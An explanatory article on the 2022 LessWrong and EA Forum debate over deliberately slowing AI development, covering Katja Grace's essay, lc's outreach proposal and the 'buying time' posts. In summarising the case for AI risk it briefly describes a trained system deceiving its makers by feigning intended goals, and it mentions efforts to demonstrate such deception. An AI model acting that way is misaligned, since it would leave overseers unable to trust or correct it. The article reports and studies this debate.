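# The 2022 LessWrong debate over deliberately slowing down AI development

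## How people worried about AI came to debate slowing it

In 2022, people who thought artificial intelligence might cause human extinction began to argue openly over whether to slow its development on purpose. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members had worried about AI for more than a decade. The best-known essay from the debate, Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), appeared there on 22 December. Grace complained that people who expected a catastrophe had dismissed a slowdown without thinking hard about it, though she did not claim to know that one would work. By a slowdown she meant any deliberate reduction in the speed of dangerous AI development, including a shift of people and money to safer work. People then disagreed mostly about practical questions: whether the public would support restraint, whether rival builders would carry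 on regardless, and how a campaign would affect relations with AI companies. Some critics also feared that a delay would lead to a faster burst of progress later.

### LessWrong and the EA Forum

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, started LessWrong in 2009 as a place to discuss how to reason well. He had already been warning about AI for years, and much of the site came to be about that subject. The EA Forum runs on the same software and shares many of LessWrong's writers. It serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. Many of them consider AI risk among the most important problems to work on. The writers on these forums, together with the researchers and funders who work on catastrophic risk from AI, make up what Grace and others call the AI safety community.

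Readers on both sites vote posts up or down, and a post's net score is its karma. Users also earn karma from votes on what they write, and on LessWrong, users with more karma have heavier votes. According to the voting guide by jimrandomh and other contributors, an ordinary click is worth 1 point from a newcomer and 2 from a user with 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote, made by clicking and holding, is worth 1 to 16 points, and a user needs 25,000 karma to give 10. A score of 500 can therefore come from far fewer than 500 people, and it leans toward the taste of regular users. Moderators also "curate" a small number of posts, in effect recommending them to all readers.

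### Why forum members feared extinction

The fear was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Nobody had built it by 2022, but several companies were trying.

In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace gave the basic argument for expecting disaster. Very capable AI will probably have goals, meaning it will try to bring about particular things in the world. People will want this because a system that can work out for itself how to carry out an instruction is more useful than a tool that someone has to steer. Those goals will probably be bad, and very smart agents pursuing bad goals are likely to make things very bad for everyone else.

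The argument depends mostly on the claim about bad goals, and Grace described two ways a system could end up with them. In the first, the makers try to give the system human values but get them slightly wrong, and the small error ruins nearly everything people care about. Yudkowsky's example was a set of values that leaves out boredom, so that the future consists of one pleasant experience repeated forever. In the second, a system might come out of training with more or less arbitrary goals, understand its situation, and deceive its makers by acting as though it had the goals they wanted.

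Grace doubted this argument, and had published a long list of counterarguments two months before her essay on slowing AI. She thought the near-miss story fitted badly with systems that learn from examples. Image generators can draw convincing faces, even though nobody could describe a face in words well enough to produce one, and a system might learn human values in the same way. She also pointed out that employers often want workers who stick to their role, so there is some economic pressure against building systems that pursue goals relentlessly. She was still worried, but many of the people to whom she recommended caution were much more certain of doom than she was.

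### The plan in 2022

The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and the community's main plan was to solve it before anyone built AGI. Members divided technical work into safety research, which aims to make AI less dangerous and includes work on alignment, and capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. Much of what LessWrong readers upvoted in December 2022 was quite technical safety research, such as a method from Redwood Research for testing explanations of what goes on inside a neural network.

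Grace parodied the history of this plan in a short dialogue. In it, some people set out to design "a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness", work on it for a decade and a half, and give up. Someone suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI instead. The designers reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and they aren't delusional. The dialogue illustrates her main criticism of the community, that it judged technical and political projects by different standards of ambition.

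The plan also depended on AI companies, which the forum posts usually call "labs". Whoever built AGI first would have to want the safety research and use it, so safety researchers had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the likely builders. In many cases they were already colleagues or friends. DeepMind's alignment researchers posted their opinions of Yudkowsky's case for doom on LessWrong in August 2022, and in December Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, explained there why he was optimistic about his company's approach. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten has a large following in the community, had observed that many safety people had gone into capabilities work and that some of them ran the organisations doing it, a point Grace repeated in her essay. For a fair number of people, campaigning against AI companies would have meant opposing someone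 they knew.

### Not speeding AI up, and slowing it down

The community had settled on a modest rule that people who feared AI should not devote their careers or fortunes to speeding up AGI. Some people had doubted even this in earlier years. Nick Beckstead, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, wrote in 2015 that faster AI progress could easily reduce the world's total exposure to the most extreme risks, because advanced AI might help against the other risks and faster progress would bring that help sooner. By 2022 Grace had not heard this argument in some time, and she described the rule against speeding AI up as popular. But in her experience, people dismissed or ignored proposals to actively slow AI down.

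The two positions require very different behaviour. Someone who turns down a job in capabilities research acts alone and provokes no conflict. To slow the whole field, that person would have to change what other people do, by persuading researchers to stop, pressing for regulation, or restricting the supply of computing power. All of these invite opposition from the people affected.

Grace cautioned that the community was large and she had only seen it through "a one-person window"; things might be different in Washington, or in other conversations in Berkeley. She also granted that people had thought about slower AI under other names. Some discussed "differential progress", which means moving effort from riskier research to safer research. Others planned for a coordinated slowdown later, for instance when companies were about to deploy dangerous systems. But she saw a lack of work on slowing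 AI now by people willing to call it that. She agreed with lc, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, that there had been something close to a taboo.

Part of the explanation is a belief about technology in general. Grace summed it up as the idea that the world must follow a more or less fixed path, so trying to avoid any part of it is both futile and extreme. She linked this belief to the technological completion conjecture from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom conjectured that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

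Read strictly, the conjecture is a weak reason to give up on slowing any technology, because it contains no dates and applies only if research continues. A person can accept that somebody will eventually build AGI and still prefer that it happen in 2060 rather than 2030, if the extra decades would go into safety research. The case that slowing is futile also depends on the claim that holding a technology back gains almost no time. Bostrom described scientists who make this claim when a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field, answering that somebody, somewhere, will do the work anyway. Grace read Bostrom as rejecting that reply. Yudkowsky came much closer to it, writing in June 2022 that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well.

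### The events of 2022

The year's debate began in despair. On 1 April California time (2 April on LessWrong), Yudkowsky announced a "Death With Dignity" strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment, on the premise that humanity had almost no chance of solving the problem in time. Within a week, other users had posted a case for "doing something else" if alignment was doomed and a proposal to convince every capabilities researcher of the danger. By February 2025, lc's post had 678 points, the most of any LessWrong post from that April and nearly twice as many as Yudkowsky's announcement.

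| Date in 2022 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 April | lc posts *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, on getting AI researchers to stop |
| 8 August | Scott Alexander publishes *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, on why the community does not fight AI companies |
| 5 and 12 November | Two forum posts urge more people to work on "buying time", meaning delaying AGI so that safety research has longer to succeed |
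| 30 November | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 December | Grace publishes *Let's think about slowing down AI* |

Grace's essay came out three weeks after ChatGPT, but her argument appears to predate it. She wrote that she had been discussing the subject with people for "many months" and collecting their objections. She had also discussed Alexander's essay, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, in an interview with Michael Trazzi, who titled that part as a rebuttal of Alexander. When Alexander linked to the interview, he doubted that she disagreed with his essay at all. ChatGPT affected Grace's audience more than her argument, because from December onward many people outside the forums had used a capable AI system themselves.

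### Grace and the reception of her essay

Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project that describes its work as answering "decision-relevant questions about the future of artificial intelligence". It is housed at MIRI, though she called it "pretty separate" in her interview with Hear This Idea. It breaks large questions, such as whether AI will advance in sudden jumps, into smaller ones that evidence can answer. For example, it has studied how fast cotton gins improved and whether Eli Whitney's was much better than earlier machines. Grace had come across people worried about AI more than ten years earlier, when she was looking for the most important problem to work on and leaning toward aid for poor countries or sustainability. They told her to worry about AI instead, and she had been trying to pin down their arguments ever since.

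Grace announced the essay on Twitter, saying that people have "like eighteen reasons to dismiss this idea out of hand" and that she disputed them. Within hours, peterhartree linked to it on the EA Forum. Grace posted the full text there on 23 December, and that copy had 339 points on 21 September 2026. The LessWrong version had 551 points on 9 April 2025, compared with 354 for the next most popular post of December 2022. That month it ranked fifth by karma among all LessWrong posts from 2022, two places below lc's post, which had 679. On 21 September 2026 it had 564 points and 182 comments.

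Moderators curated the essay on both LessWrong and the EA Forum, but not everyone who approved of the essay fully supported its cause. The LessWrong moderator who curated it expressed broad scepticism about existing efforts at coordination, and one EA Forum reader supported the curation there while slightly opposing slowdowns.

LessWrong holds an annual review in which users look back at posts that are at least a year old and vote on which mattered most. Voting on the posts of 2022 opened on 15 January 2024, and 333 people took part. Of the 5,330 posts published that year, 168 reached the final vote. LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists Grace's post fourth, behind Yudkowsky's two statements of despair and a reply to him by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The essay by lc came 29th despite its high karma.

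## Grace's case for taking a slowdown seriously

Grace wrote that she had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI would be wise, but she defended two modest claims. The first was that the "naive first-pass guess" about whether to slow some AI research should be a strong "probably". The second was that people should think a decent amount before they write off such a large range of options. She said people around her usually answered "of course not" and then tended to avoid the topic.

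By the end of the essay, Grace "could go either way" on near-term attempts to slow AI, with a tentative guess of yes. This is consistent with the strong "probably" in her thesis, which describes where someone who fears extinction should start, before looking at anything in detail. Someone could therefore agree with the thesis, study every proposal, and reject them all. Sharmake, the EA Forum reader who supported the essay's curation, came close to doing so in the comments under Grace's own copy, agreeing with the individual arguments but not with a slowdown.

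The thesis is also conditional, because Grace was addressing people who already thought AI might destroy the world. When Hear This Idea asked for her basic case in 2023, she said that if something might kill you, it is good to have more time, even if nobody yet has a process for making it safe. A person who considers the risk negligible has no reason to start from "probably", and the essay contains little to change their mind.

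Grace spends most of the essay rebutting reasons to dismiss a slowdown. Her tweet about "like eighteen reasons" matches its contents, which are three objections from Scott Alexander, seven more that she had heard, and eight motives or habits of thought that she suspected. She answered the fear of rivals with simple game models, denied that caution would betray AI researchers, and thought faster development could be either safer or more dangerous. To show that restraint is normal, she listed valuable technologies that people have held back. The rest of her case is more general arguments about how to approach the question.

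### What counts as slowing down

Grace counted three kinds of change as slowing down dangerous AI:

- AI progress as a whole becomes slower, for example because general funding for AI declines.
- People and money move from work that leads more directly to danger into other work, as they might if worry about very large AI models became widespread.
- Developers halt a category of work until they can be very confident that it is safe. If a type of system is unsafe by nature, the halt could be permanent.

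Someone can want one of these without the others. A supporter of slowing AI in Grace's sense need not want less AI overall, since researchers could leave giant general-purpose models for small medical ones and the field could keep growing as fast as before. Grace also included rules that are meant to improve safety and cause delay only as a side effect.

Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, agreed with many of Grace's specific points but found the title and thesis "somewhat incongruent with the content". In a comment on 23 December under peterhartree's link to the essay, he objected to putting so much under one name. Cutting investment in computing power, releasing systems more cautiously, agreeing on best practices and raising the alarm seemed to him very different things, many of which were already happening. He suggested that slowing AI should mean reducing the rate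 at which the world's best or average AI capabilities improve, regardless of whether or how anyone deploys them. By that definition, a company that trains a stronger model and keeps it private has not slowed AI. Brundage thought many of Grace's arguments were really arguments for AI policy in general.

Another user, Seo Sanghyeon, replied that restraint in deployment would slow AI even in Brundage's sense, because companies that released less would have less money for research. Brundage answered two days later that the link was fairly weak. He said that cheaper computing was an important driver of progress and had historically come mostly from general advances in chips, from video games, and from AI products well short of the most powerful. DeepMind had been useful to its owner, Google, through things like speech synthesis, and people described it as a long-term investment that did not need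 immediate revenue. He also thought companies had plenty of room to be more careful without cancelling releases, since safety was limited mostly by a shortage of good ideas and of people to carry them out. He warned repeatedly that this might change as more companies deployed powerful language models. Companies such as OpenAI now sell access to their strongest models, so Seo's objection has more force than it did in 2022.

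Grace could fairly reply that she had stated her broad definition near the top and acknowledged that some versions already received serious attention under other names. She was complaining about people's reflex to dismiss slowdown proposals, which tended to apply to mild and drastic ones alike. Brundage agreed that there was relatively little work on slowing AI in his narrower sense. But his criticism limits how much the essay can establish. A reader persuaded that companies should agree on when to pause a release may still reject a cut in the world's supply of computing power. Grace later gave more weight to such differences. In 2023 she told Hear This Idea that she had been thinking about whether slowing AI was good and what it should look like, because slowing the start of training runs differs from slowing releases.

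### The double standard

Grace objected that people were less ambitious about slowing AI than about making it safe, and called this "maybe my strongest view". She accepted that slowing AI to good effect would be hard. But the alternative was to design acceptably safe versions of machines that could take over the world before anyone else designed dangerous versions, and people treated the enormous difficulty of that project as a reason for enormous effort. Grace thought it far from obvious that slowing AI was much harder, so difficulty alone could not justify dismissing it.

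This is an argument about consistency, and it does not show that a slowdown would work. Someone could accept it and become equally pessimistic about both projects. There are also reasonable reasons to treat them differently. Sharmake quoted one from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, who thought his limited resources were better spent on good alignment techniques than on trying to prevent AGI. Shah said this reason was specific to him. It explains why a technical researcher would do technical research, but it applies less well to the funders, writers and policy specialists who were also in the AI safety community.

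A LessWrong commenter made a similar point more generally, arguing that if doubling the speed of safety work takes fewer resources than halving the speed of AI progress, people with limited resources should always choose to speed up safety work. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but applying it requires estimating the resources each would take, which is the kind of thinking Grace was asking for.

Failure also has different consequences for the two projects. When a line of alignment research fails, the researchers have mostly lost their own time, whereas a political campaign that fails or raises a false alarm could make the next one harder. An interviewer from Hear This Idea asked Grace whether people who worry about AI might have a fixed amount of social capital, or trust, that they should save for when it matters. She thought of it more as a bet, in which winning would leave them with more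 trust than before. She liked the odds because AI would probably go on looking scary. People also want more from AI than survival, such as knowing how a system reached a decision about their lives, which she thought was "totally out of the question" at the time. Her answer is less reassuring about a campaign that fails outright, since people may never find out whether its warnings were right.

Another LessWrong commenter rejected the premise of the comparison. In Grace's opening dialogue, the people who fear AI say "We should design a godlike super-AI of perfect goodness", and the commenter called the word "we" a "sleight of hand". The commenter argued that a vast industry was building the godlike AI, while some forum members only researched how to point the resulting systems at particular targets. If forum members founded an AGI company, the commenter estimated, it would come in fifth place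 and speed up AGI by six weeks, "generously".

If the commenter is right, the community's technical project was smaller than Grace's parody implies, and so is the gap in ambition. But the technical plan also relied on influencing outsiders, since AI companies would have to adopt the research. Grace also criticized careless uses of "we". She wrote that people tended to plan on behalf of the AI safety community or the United States and to give up if that group had no good options, even though somebody else might be better placed to act and they could talk to that person.

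### Ordinary ways to slow AI

Grace suspected that the phrase "slowing down AI" made people picture either terrorism or an "implausibly utopian global agreement", neither of which invites much further thought. She listed duller possibilities, some of which are shown in the table, and pointed out that different people are best placed to carry out each one.

| Who acts | What they could do |
| --- | --- |
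| AI researchers | Stop advancing AI, and organise with colleagues who also think their work might kill everyone |
| Investors and funders | Move money from projects that produce large, poorly understood capabilities to projects that help people understand them |
| AI companies | Agree on precautions for well-defined future situations; publish less research that helps competitors |
| Governments and chip sellers | Reduce the computing power available for AI through regulation, trade policy or choices about whom to supply |
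| Scientific journals | Check a result and announce that it exists, but keep the details private and record who found it first |
| Writers and campaigners | Demonstrate the risks, write opinion pieces or science fiction, and attach stigma to risky actions |

The scheme for journals has a precedent. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues tried to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Some authors sent papers to journals to establish their claim to a finding and asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. Szilard also suggested giving scientists funding in place of credit, though Grace was not sure anyone had put that into practice.

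Some of the other items involve more conflict, such as getting people to stop even if they disagree, through negotiation, payment or "public reproof". Lizka, the moderator who curated the essay on the EA Forum, commented under Grace's copy that she really appreciated the list and that more people should read it. The list is good evidence that slowing AI need not mean sabotage, but it is weaker evidence that slowing AI is feasible, because Grace did not estimate how much time any item would gain or what it would cost. When Hear This Idea asked her in 2023 which actions deserved more study, she had no list ready, but she suggested exploring whether the United States could slow down a lot on its own, as a signal to China that it took the danger seriously. Earlier in the interview, she said she was tempted simply to help many people understand the situation, because she expected well-meaning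 people in different positions to notice opportunities that others could not see.

Many of these actions work better if a lot of people take part, and Grace argued that this does not require a world government. Almost everyone avoids eating sand because almost nobody benefits from it. Similarly, if AI really is likely to kill the people who build it, accurate information might achieve much of what would otherwise require a treaty. Failing that, stigma could keep people out of the field even if they did not share the worry, just as people who find Victorian clothes more beautiful don't wear them in the street because it would now be weird.

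One commenter replied that the choice rarely looks like eating sand. A developer usually decides whether to build a system slightly better than the current best one. Most of the time this goes well and produces something useful, and nobody knows when the next step would be fatal. This is a serious problem for the part of Grace's argument that relies on self-interest. Stigma and regulation could still restrain someone who expects to profit from the next step, but people would first have to create them.

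### The value of a short delay

Yudkowsky had argued that if the leading developers held back, others would soon build the same thing. Grace was willing to assume that even huge efforts might gain only a couple of years. She thought this could well be worth it, since alignment and policy work would continue in the meantime. A year's delay also gives the world eight billion person-years, so the benefit would be large even if only a tiny part of that time went to something useful.

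The political situation might also improve. Geopolitics changes fairly often, so if the main obstacle is an uncooperative government, each year brings some chance of a change. Public opinion can shift even faster, as it did when the coronavirus was spreading in February 2020. A campaign that wins a one-year delay may therefore have a decent chance of persuading people to extend it.

Grace added that random events would be better than certain doom, but the strength of that argument depends heavily on how bad the default is. Almost any surprise would be an improvement for someone nearly certain of extinction, while someone who puts the risk at 10% has much more to lose, since a couple of years could also bring a war or a less cautious developer. Her point about ongoing work is stronger because it assumes only that some of the work is useful.

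In 2023 she added on Hear This Idea that if systems arrive more slowly, people have more chance to notice problems and respond, and it is less likely that one group or AI system will suddenly gain a great deal of control. She also saw value in slowing AI before it was strictly necessary, because people would get practice and learn that it was possible, and because it is probably easier to stop a project before particular people stand to make "piles of money next year" from it.

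Grace disputed the idea that AI could be slowed by a year or two at most. It seemed to her that regulation or public distaste often delays a technology much longer. Other people worried that AI research would never restart after a halt and humanity would never reach space. That worry sounded so wild to her that she suspected she was missing some of the reasoning.

### Clumsy regulation

A common objection was that regulators would make the wrong rules because they do not understand advanced AI, partly because it does not exist yet. Under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment", Grace answered that poorly informed rules slow things down every day, usually by accident. Grace argued that breaking a car takes far less knowledge than making it run well, and that people who dislike genetic engineering have likewise seriously impeded it without knowing how it works. Grace tentatively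 expected that broad efforts to slow work related to AI would slow AI overall, even if they were poorly aimed.

This is plausible for the first of her three meanings, a general reduction in speed. The other two, moving people from dangerous work to safer work and halting only the dangerous work, require more skill because a regulator has to be able to tell the two kinds of work apart. Shah, again as quoted by Sharmake under Grace's post, gave the example of the public demanding limits on computing power for AGI companies. The limits might bind companies that talk about AGI and employ safety teams, but miss companies that dismiss the risk and say they are just building powerful tools.

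Even the claim about general speed has possible exceptions. One LessWrong commenter weakly guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly sooner, because researchers would stop making models bigger and work on better algorithms instead. The guess is right only if the gains from better algorithms outweigh the losses from smaller models. Neither Grace nor the commenter offered evidence about the size of either effect, and Grace's general rule about breaking things doesn't settle the question.

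Another commenter thought that, with some further assumptions, this part of the essay was in "major internal tension" with a later passage where Grace rejected the charge of Luddism. She wrote that supporters of technology should want excellent technologies and avoid terrible ones, and that opposing AGI that will probably destroy the world is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. This is a fair defence of choosing carefully which technologies to oppose, but it fits awkwardly with welcoming rules that obstruct nearby technologies indiscriminately.

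In LessWrong's later annual review, one user discussing Grace's essay observed that the arguments against AI that had gained the most support concerned lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. The reviewer thought that anyone who accepted these arguments would have to oppose a large share of technological progress. The reviewer still ranked the essay among the most important posts of 2022 and thought Grace had dealt with such considerations "pretty well".

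The best reply on Grace's behalf is that a person can aim to be selective and still accept clumsy rules when better ones are unavailable. Such rules would delay some useful AI, but that loss could be worth accepting if the chance of extinction is substantial. The reply gets weaker as the estimated risk falls, so here too Grace's case depends on readers who are already very worried.

### Robustly good actions

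Grace also argued that the less thought people have given to a question, the more they should stick to actions that are good on almost any view of the world. Other actions are good only if a specific and elaborate theory is correct, and terrible if it is wrong. Someone who suddenly thinks of taking out a large loan for a fancy car, for example, should probably not do it, but after a month of thought they might have grounds to believe that their case is unusual. Grace put slowing the development of dangerous technology in the first group and encouraging an arms race between superpowers in the second. She felt that people worried about AI were adopting the elaborate plan straight away and then not thinking about it any more.

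A commenter pointed out that many people close to the US government would sort the examples the other way round. To them, staying ahead of China in every technology is obviously good, and the belief that AI might kill everyone is the specific theory that would be terrible to act on if it were wrong. The reviewer who had noticed the arguments about jobs and copyright also argued that there should be a huge presumption against stopping almost any technology, because technological progress has been the main force behind humanity's success.

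Grace's wording partly protects her, because she was talking about dangerous technology. But the official in Washington disputes that AI is dangerous enough to count, so the rule cannot persuade that official. It has more force for her intended readers, who already accept the danger, though even for them it favours some items on her list over others. Turning down a job in capabilities research is about as robust as an action can be, while a plan to control the global trade in computer chips relies on many assumptions about how other countries will respond.

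### Diagnoses of the people who said no

Besides her arguments about delay, regulation and robust actions, Grace offered explanations of why people on the other side had given slowing AI so little thought. The best known is the "can't do attitude". If you invite an enthusiastic friend to the beach, they will find a way to get there without towels or transport, while a reluctant friend will mention a parcel that is due, then the wind, then a jacket that needs washing, raising a new problem each time you solve the last. To Grace, people seemed to respond to slowing AI like the reluctant friend. She wrote that if they had treated alignment that way, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

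Grace argues that similar difficulties deserve similar ambition. She also claims, from observing her acquaintances, that people were applying a double standard. Her acquaintances could answer this second claim by showing that they had weighed the two projects and found slowing AI much harder.

Grace also suspected other motives that she described as "less endorsable or less altruistic or more silly". Some people hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to give them very long lives, and a delay might mean dying just before it came. Grace doubted that they faced this choice, since narrower AI might do a lot for medicine, though she noted that others disagreed. Some people loved what technology had done for humanity and found it painful to appear to side with Luddites. Others found working out how to build a mind too interesting to give up. Many people also dislike conflict, so they felt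 that getting in the way of someone else's project needed more justification than working on their own.

Grace also noticed that people tend to treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. They treat a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all, and call a regulation worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. She thought this was a bad habit because real quantities are usually finite, but added that her criticism was "very possibly" unfair.

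Even an accurate diagnosis would not show that the opponents were wrong, since a researcher who loves the work may also have correctly predicted that a slowdown would fail. One commenter argued that many of the attitudes Grace listed looked like sound rules of thumb that are dangerous for societies to abandon. Reluctance to obstruct other people's projects, for example, usually protects useful work from busybodies. Grace's evidence came mainly from her own conversations. She had the impression that people moved toward her views when she argued with them in person, which suggests that some had not thought the matter through, but she did not report how many people moved.

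## Proposals to ask researchers to stop and to buy time

In April 2022, eight months before Grace asked people to think about slowing AI, lc published a post urging them to start doing it. The post addressed readers who believed that AGI would probably kill everyone and that alignment research had little hope of preventing it. lc argued that since the purpose of alignment work was to prevent or delay a catastrophe, the more pessimistic these readers were about alignment, the more time they should spend on slowing AGI down, for instance by persuading the top researchers to stop.

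### The comparison with Iran's nuclear programme

lc compared the situation to Israel's efforts against an Iranian nuclear bomb. Israel has built missile defences such as Iron Dome, but it is a small country and, by lc's account, fairly pessimistic about relying on them. So it also tries to delay the bomb. It gets allies to impose sanctions, sabotages facilities and encourages nuclear scientists to defect. Israeli strategists would not be satisfied by the argument that Iran will get the bomb eventually anyway. Iran might never get it, or might get it only after many people now living have died, and every day without it is a gain. In this comparison alignment research corresponds to missile defence, and lc thought the community had neglected the other half of the strategy. lc wanted outreach and nonviolent resistance, not sabotage.

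One commenter thought the comparison failed because Iran is a single state with a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges. If DeepMind and OpenAI closed, the commenter argued, other companies would hire their staff, and researchers in neighbouring fields could retrain. lc replied that few organisations were making real progress toward AGI, and that much of the progress came from ideas that a handful of top teams published for status. But lc accepted that delaying tactics would probably fail once few secrets were left, or once everyone knew that one to ten billion dollars would buy AGI. Companies have since invested far more than that in AI, so lc's argument is weaker than it was in 2022.

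Another commenter noted that the most worried researchers are the most likely to quit, which would leave AGI to colleagues who worry less. Someone replied that outreach might more often make researchers concerned without overcoming the inertia that keeps them in their jobs, and that they could then push their employers toward alignment work. That would be useful, though it would achieve much less than getting them to stop.

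### Was the subject taboo?

lc had been surprised to learn, informally, that this sort of thinking was "quasi-taboo". Early commenters quoted the word as plain "taboo" and several of them disputed it. One had discussed the idea with various people on and off for five years, and pointed out that people can disagree with a proposal without forbidding it. Another had always found the idea obvious and felt free to brainstorm about it. lc conceded that the word was wrong, but still reported "a lot of weird resistance". Others recognised the feeling. One compared it to a shop clerk asking why they were buying so many canned goods very early in the covid pandemic.

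Both sides could be right, since people can discuss an idea privately for years while hardly anyone publishes it. A commenter on a later thread had asked a safety researcher at a major AI company about people who say it is bad to speed up AI research. The researcher looked afraid and said the subject was hard to think about because it might cause conflict with colleagues. If well-placed people keep quiet for this reason, outsiders may mistake their silence for an expert judgement that slowing AI is a bad idea. The commenter wasn't sure this was happening, and also knew thoughtful people who sincerely preferred to get AI soon.

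### An hour with EleutherAI

lc had tried the strategy once. EleutherAI was a nonprofit collective that built large language models like OpenAI's and released them to the public. Many members knew the arguments about AI risk and agreed with them. lc went into the group's chat channel on alignment and told them, roughly, that they seemed to be speeding up the deaths of everyone on the planet. They replied with a standard post defending their approach. lc said it made no sense, and a polite argument with Leo Gao and a couple of others followed for an hour or so.

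By the end of the conversation, some members had admitted that one of their technical blog posts was bad. Some also confessed to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing cool things, however dangerous. Soon afterwards, the group tried to use its models for alignment research. lc felt that the conversation had helped, but had "no idea" whether it had in the long term.

This is weak evidence that outreach works. EleutherAI had already hinted in writing at the steps it then took, so it might have taken them without the outreach. Its members already accepted the danger. One commenter warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not, and expected lc's opening line to go badly at DeepMind. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, worried more generally that hostile outreach would make researchers reject better attempts later.

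lc's answer was to ask for an institution that could do the job properly. It could talk to the same people more than once, test different approaches against each other and help researchers find other careers. lc didn't have "the gumption" to found one and begged somebody else to. Several commenters offered to help, and one of them circulated a spreadsheet for volunteers.

### Other ways out of despair

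*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, a companion to lc's post from the same week, used the same idea to challenge MIRI. It described someone who is more than 99% sure that the approach they know best will fail, and who therefore recommends that everyone keep working on it. The writer did not claim that this was Yudkowsky's position but found it hard to see how the two differed. The alternatives the writer considered neglected included moving much of the field from capabilities to safety, and an international agreement to build many narrow AI systems instead of a general one.

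The post quotes a commenter who wanted people to win a ban on gain-of-function research before they tried anything as hard as AGI. Gain-of-function experiments can make viruses more dangerous, so a ban looks like an easier version of the same political problem. Winning one would give campaigners experience, and losing would show them sooner that they had been too optimistic. A defender of this idea said that researchers often attack a hard technical problem by solving a simplified one first. Someone replied that a campaign against gain-of-function research might take eight years to succeed, which could be too late for AGI. Another commenter asked how much effort the community had ever put into such a ban compared with alignment. That seems to me the better reply, because the absence of a ban is poor evidence of how hard one would be to get if hardly anyone in the community had tried.

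Later that year, a LessWrong user posting as Norman Borlaug made a more political proposal. In *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, Borlaug complained of knowing nobody who worked on slowing capabilities research, and proposed to slow it with the kind of "stupid regulations" that modern societies produce in abundance. A committee on "AI bias and public welfare" would have to approve every new advanced model. Academics would have to show that a system could do no harm before they published. A publicity campaign would feature people who had lost their jobs to AI. Borlaug wanted the rules to be clumsy on purpose, and wanted to promote them with arguments about something other than extinction. Grace later argued that clumsy rules can also slow a technology by accident.

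Commenters objected to the pretence, arguing that a group that supports rules for reasons it does not believe will lose people's trust when they find out, and will have weakened the norms that restrain its opponents. Another commenter cited Germany's closure of nuclear plants, one of Borlaug's own examples of obstructive regulation, to argue that rules against a visible danger can favour a worse alternative that regulators overlook, in this case coal.

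About a year later, Borlaug wrote that the post had come from a less careful and quite emotional state of mind. Borlaug now proposed requiring new systems to pass safety benchmarks and be reasonably interpretable, meaning that people can work out what is happening inside them. If enough people accepted the danger, governments could also cap the computing power used to train a model, and lower the cap over time because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. A falling cap needs no cover story, and it partly answers the commenter under Grace's essay who thought that limits on large training runs would simply drive researchers to improve their algorithms.

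### The November plan

*Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022) was the most detailed proposal. Akash (who also posts as Orpheus16) wrote it with Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen, and all three had until recently encouraged almost everyone they met to do technical research. They estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment, and wanted an even split between that and buying time. They put the share of competent community-builders doing typical recruitment work, mostly of new alignment researchers, at about 90%, and wanted 70% to do that and 30% to buy time. A later version of the post gives ranges instead, with 40–60% of researchers and 20–40% of community-builders buying time.

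They expected AGI in 5 to 15 years and thought existing alignment methods were unlikely to work. They also thought a few exceptional people do most of the valuable alignment research, while many more could do useful work on delaying AGI. A typical graduate of SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, could perhaps write a paper showing how a system learns the wrong goal, but probably wouldn't invent a new approach to alignment. They roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality, but were still revising the calculation when they published.

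The follow-up post, *Ways to buy time*, lists what people could do. Its main suggestions were these:

| Activity | How it might delay AGI |
| --- | --- |
| Talk directly to AGI researchers | Some have not heard the arguments about risk, and others have doubts that a conversation could address |
| Demonstrate deception or other alignment failures in real models | A company that sees the evidence might postpone a release |
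| Bring AGI researchers and alignment researchers together at events | Companies might trust each other more and agree on precautions |
| Write papers that tie the arguments to present-day systems | Researchers who distrust philosophical arguments might accept concrete ones |
| Find flaws in the alignment methods that companies plan to use | Companies might stop assuming that those methods will be enough |

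The three writers ranked direct outreach, demonstrations and events as the most important. They thought one or two very competent teams could run all the events needed, while five or more teams could work on demonstrations. One existing example of demonstration work was Beth Barnes's evaluations project, which later became the independent evaluator METR. It was developing tests that could show a company, before release, that its model was dangerous.

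Little of this resembles a campaign to stop AI. David Johnston asked on the EA Forum why the three did not call their proposal "persuading AI researchers", since delay was only one possible result. The name matters because their strongest argument was specifically about delay.

### The multiplier argument

A year's delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year. Emrik, an EA Forum user, wrote that no other sentence had changed their mind so much or so fast, and expressed the reasoning as a formula.

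Suppose N researchers each do w units of useful work a year, and AGI is t years away. One person who spends those years on research contributes wt. If that person instead delays AGI by d years, the others can all work for d years longer, which adds about Nwd. The w cancels out, so delay is the better choice when Nd is greater than t. Dividing t by N gives the delay at which the two choices are equal:

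| Researchers (N) | Years until AGI (t) | Break-even delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10 | 4 months |
| 300 | 5 | 6 days |
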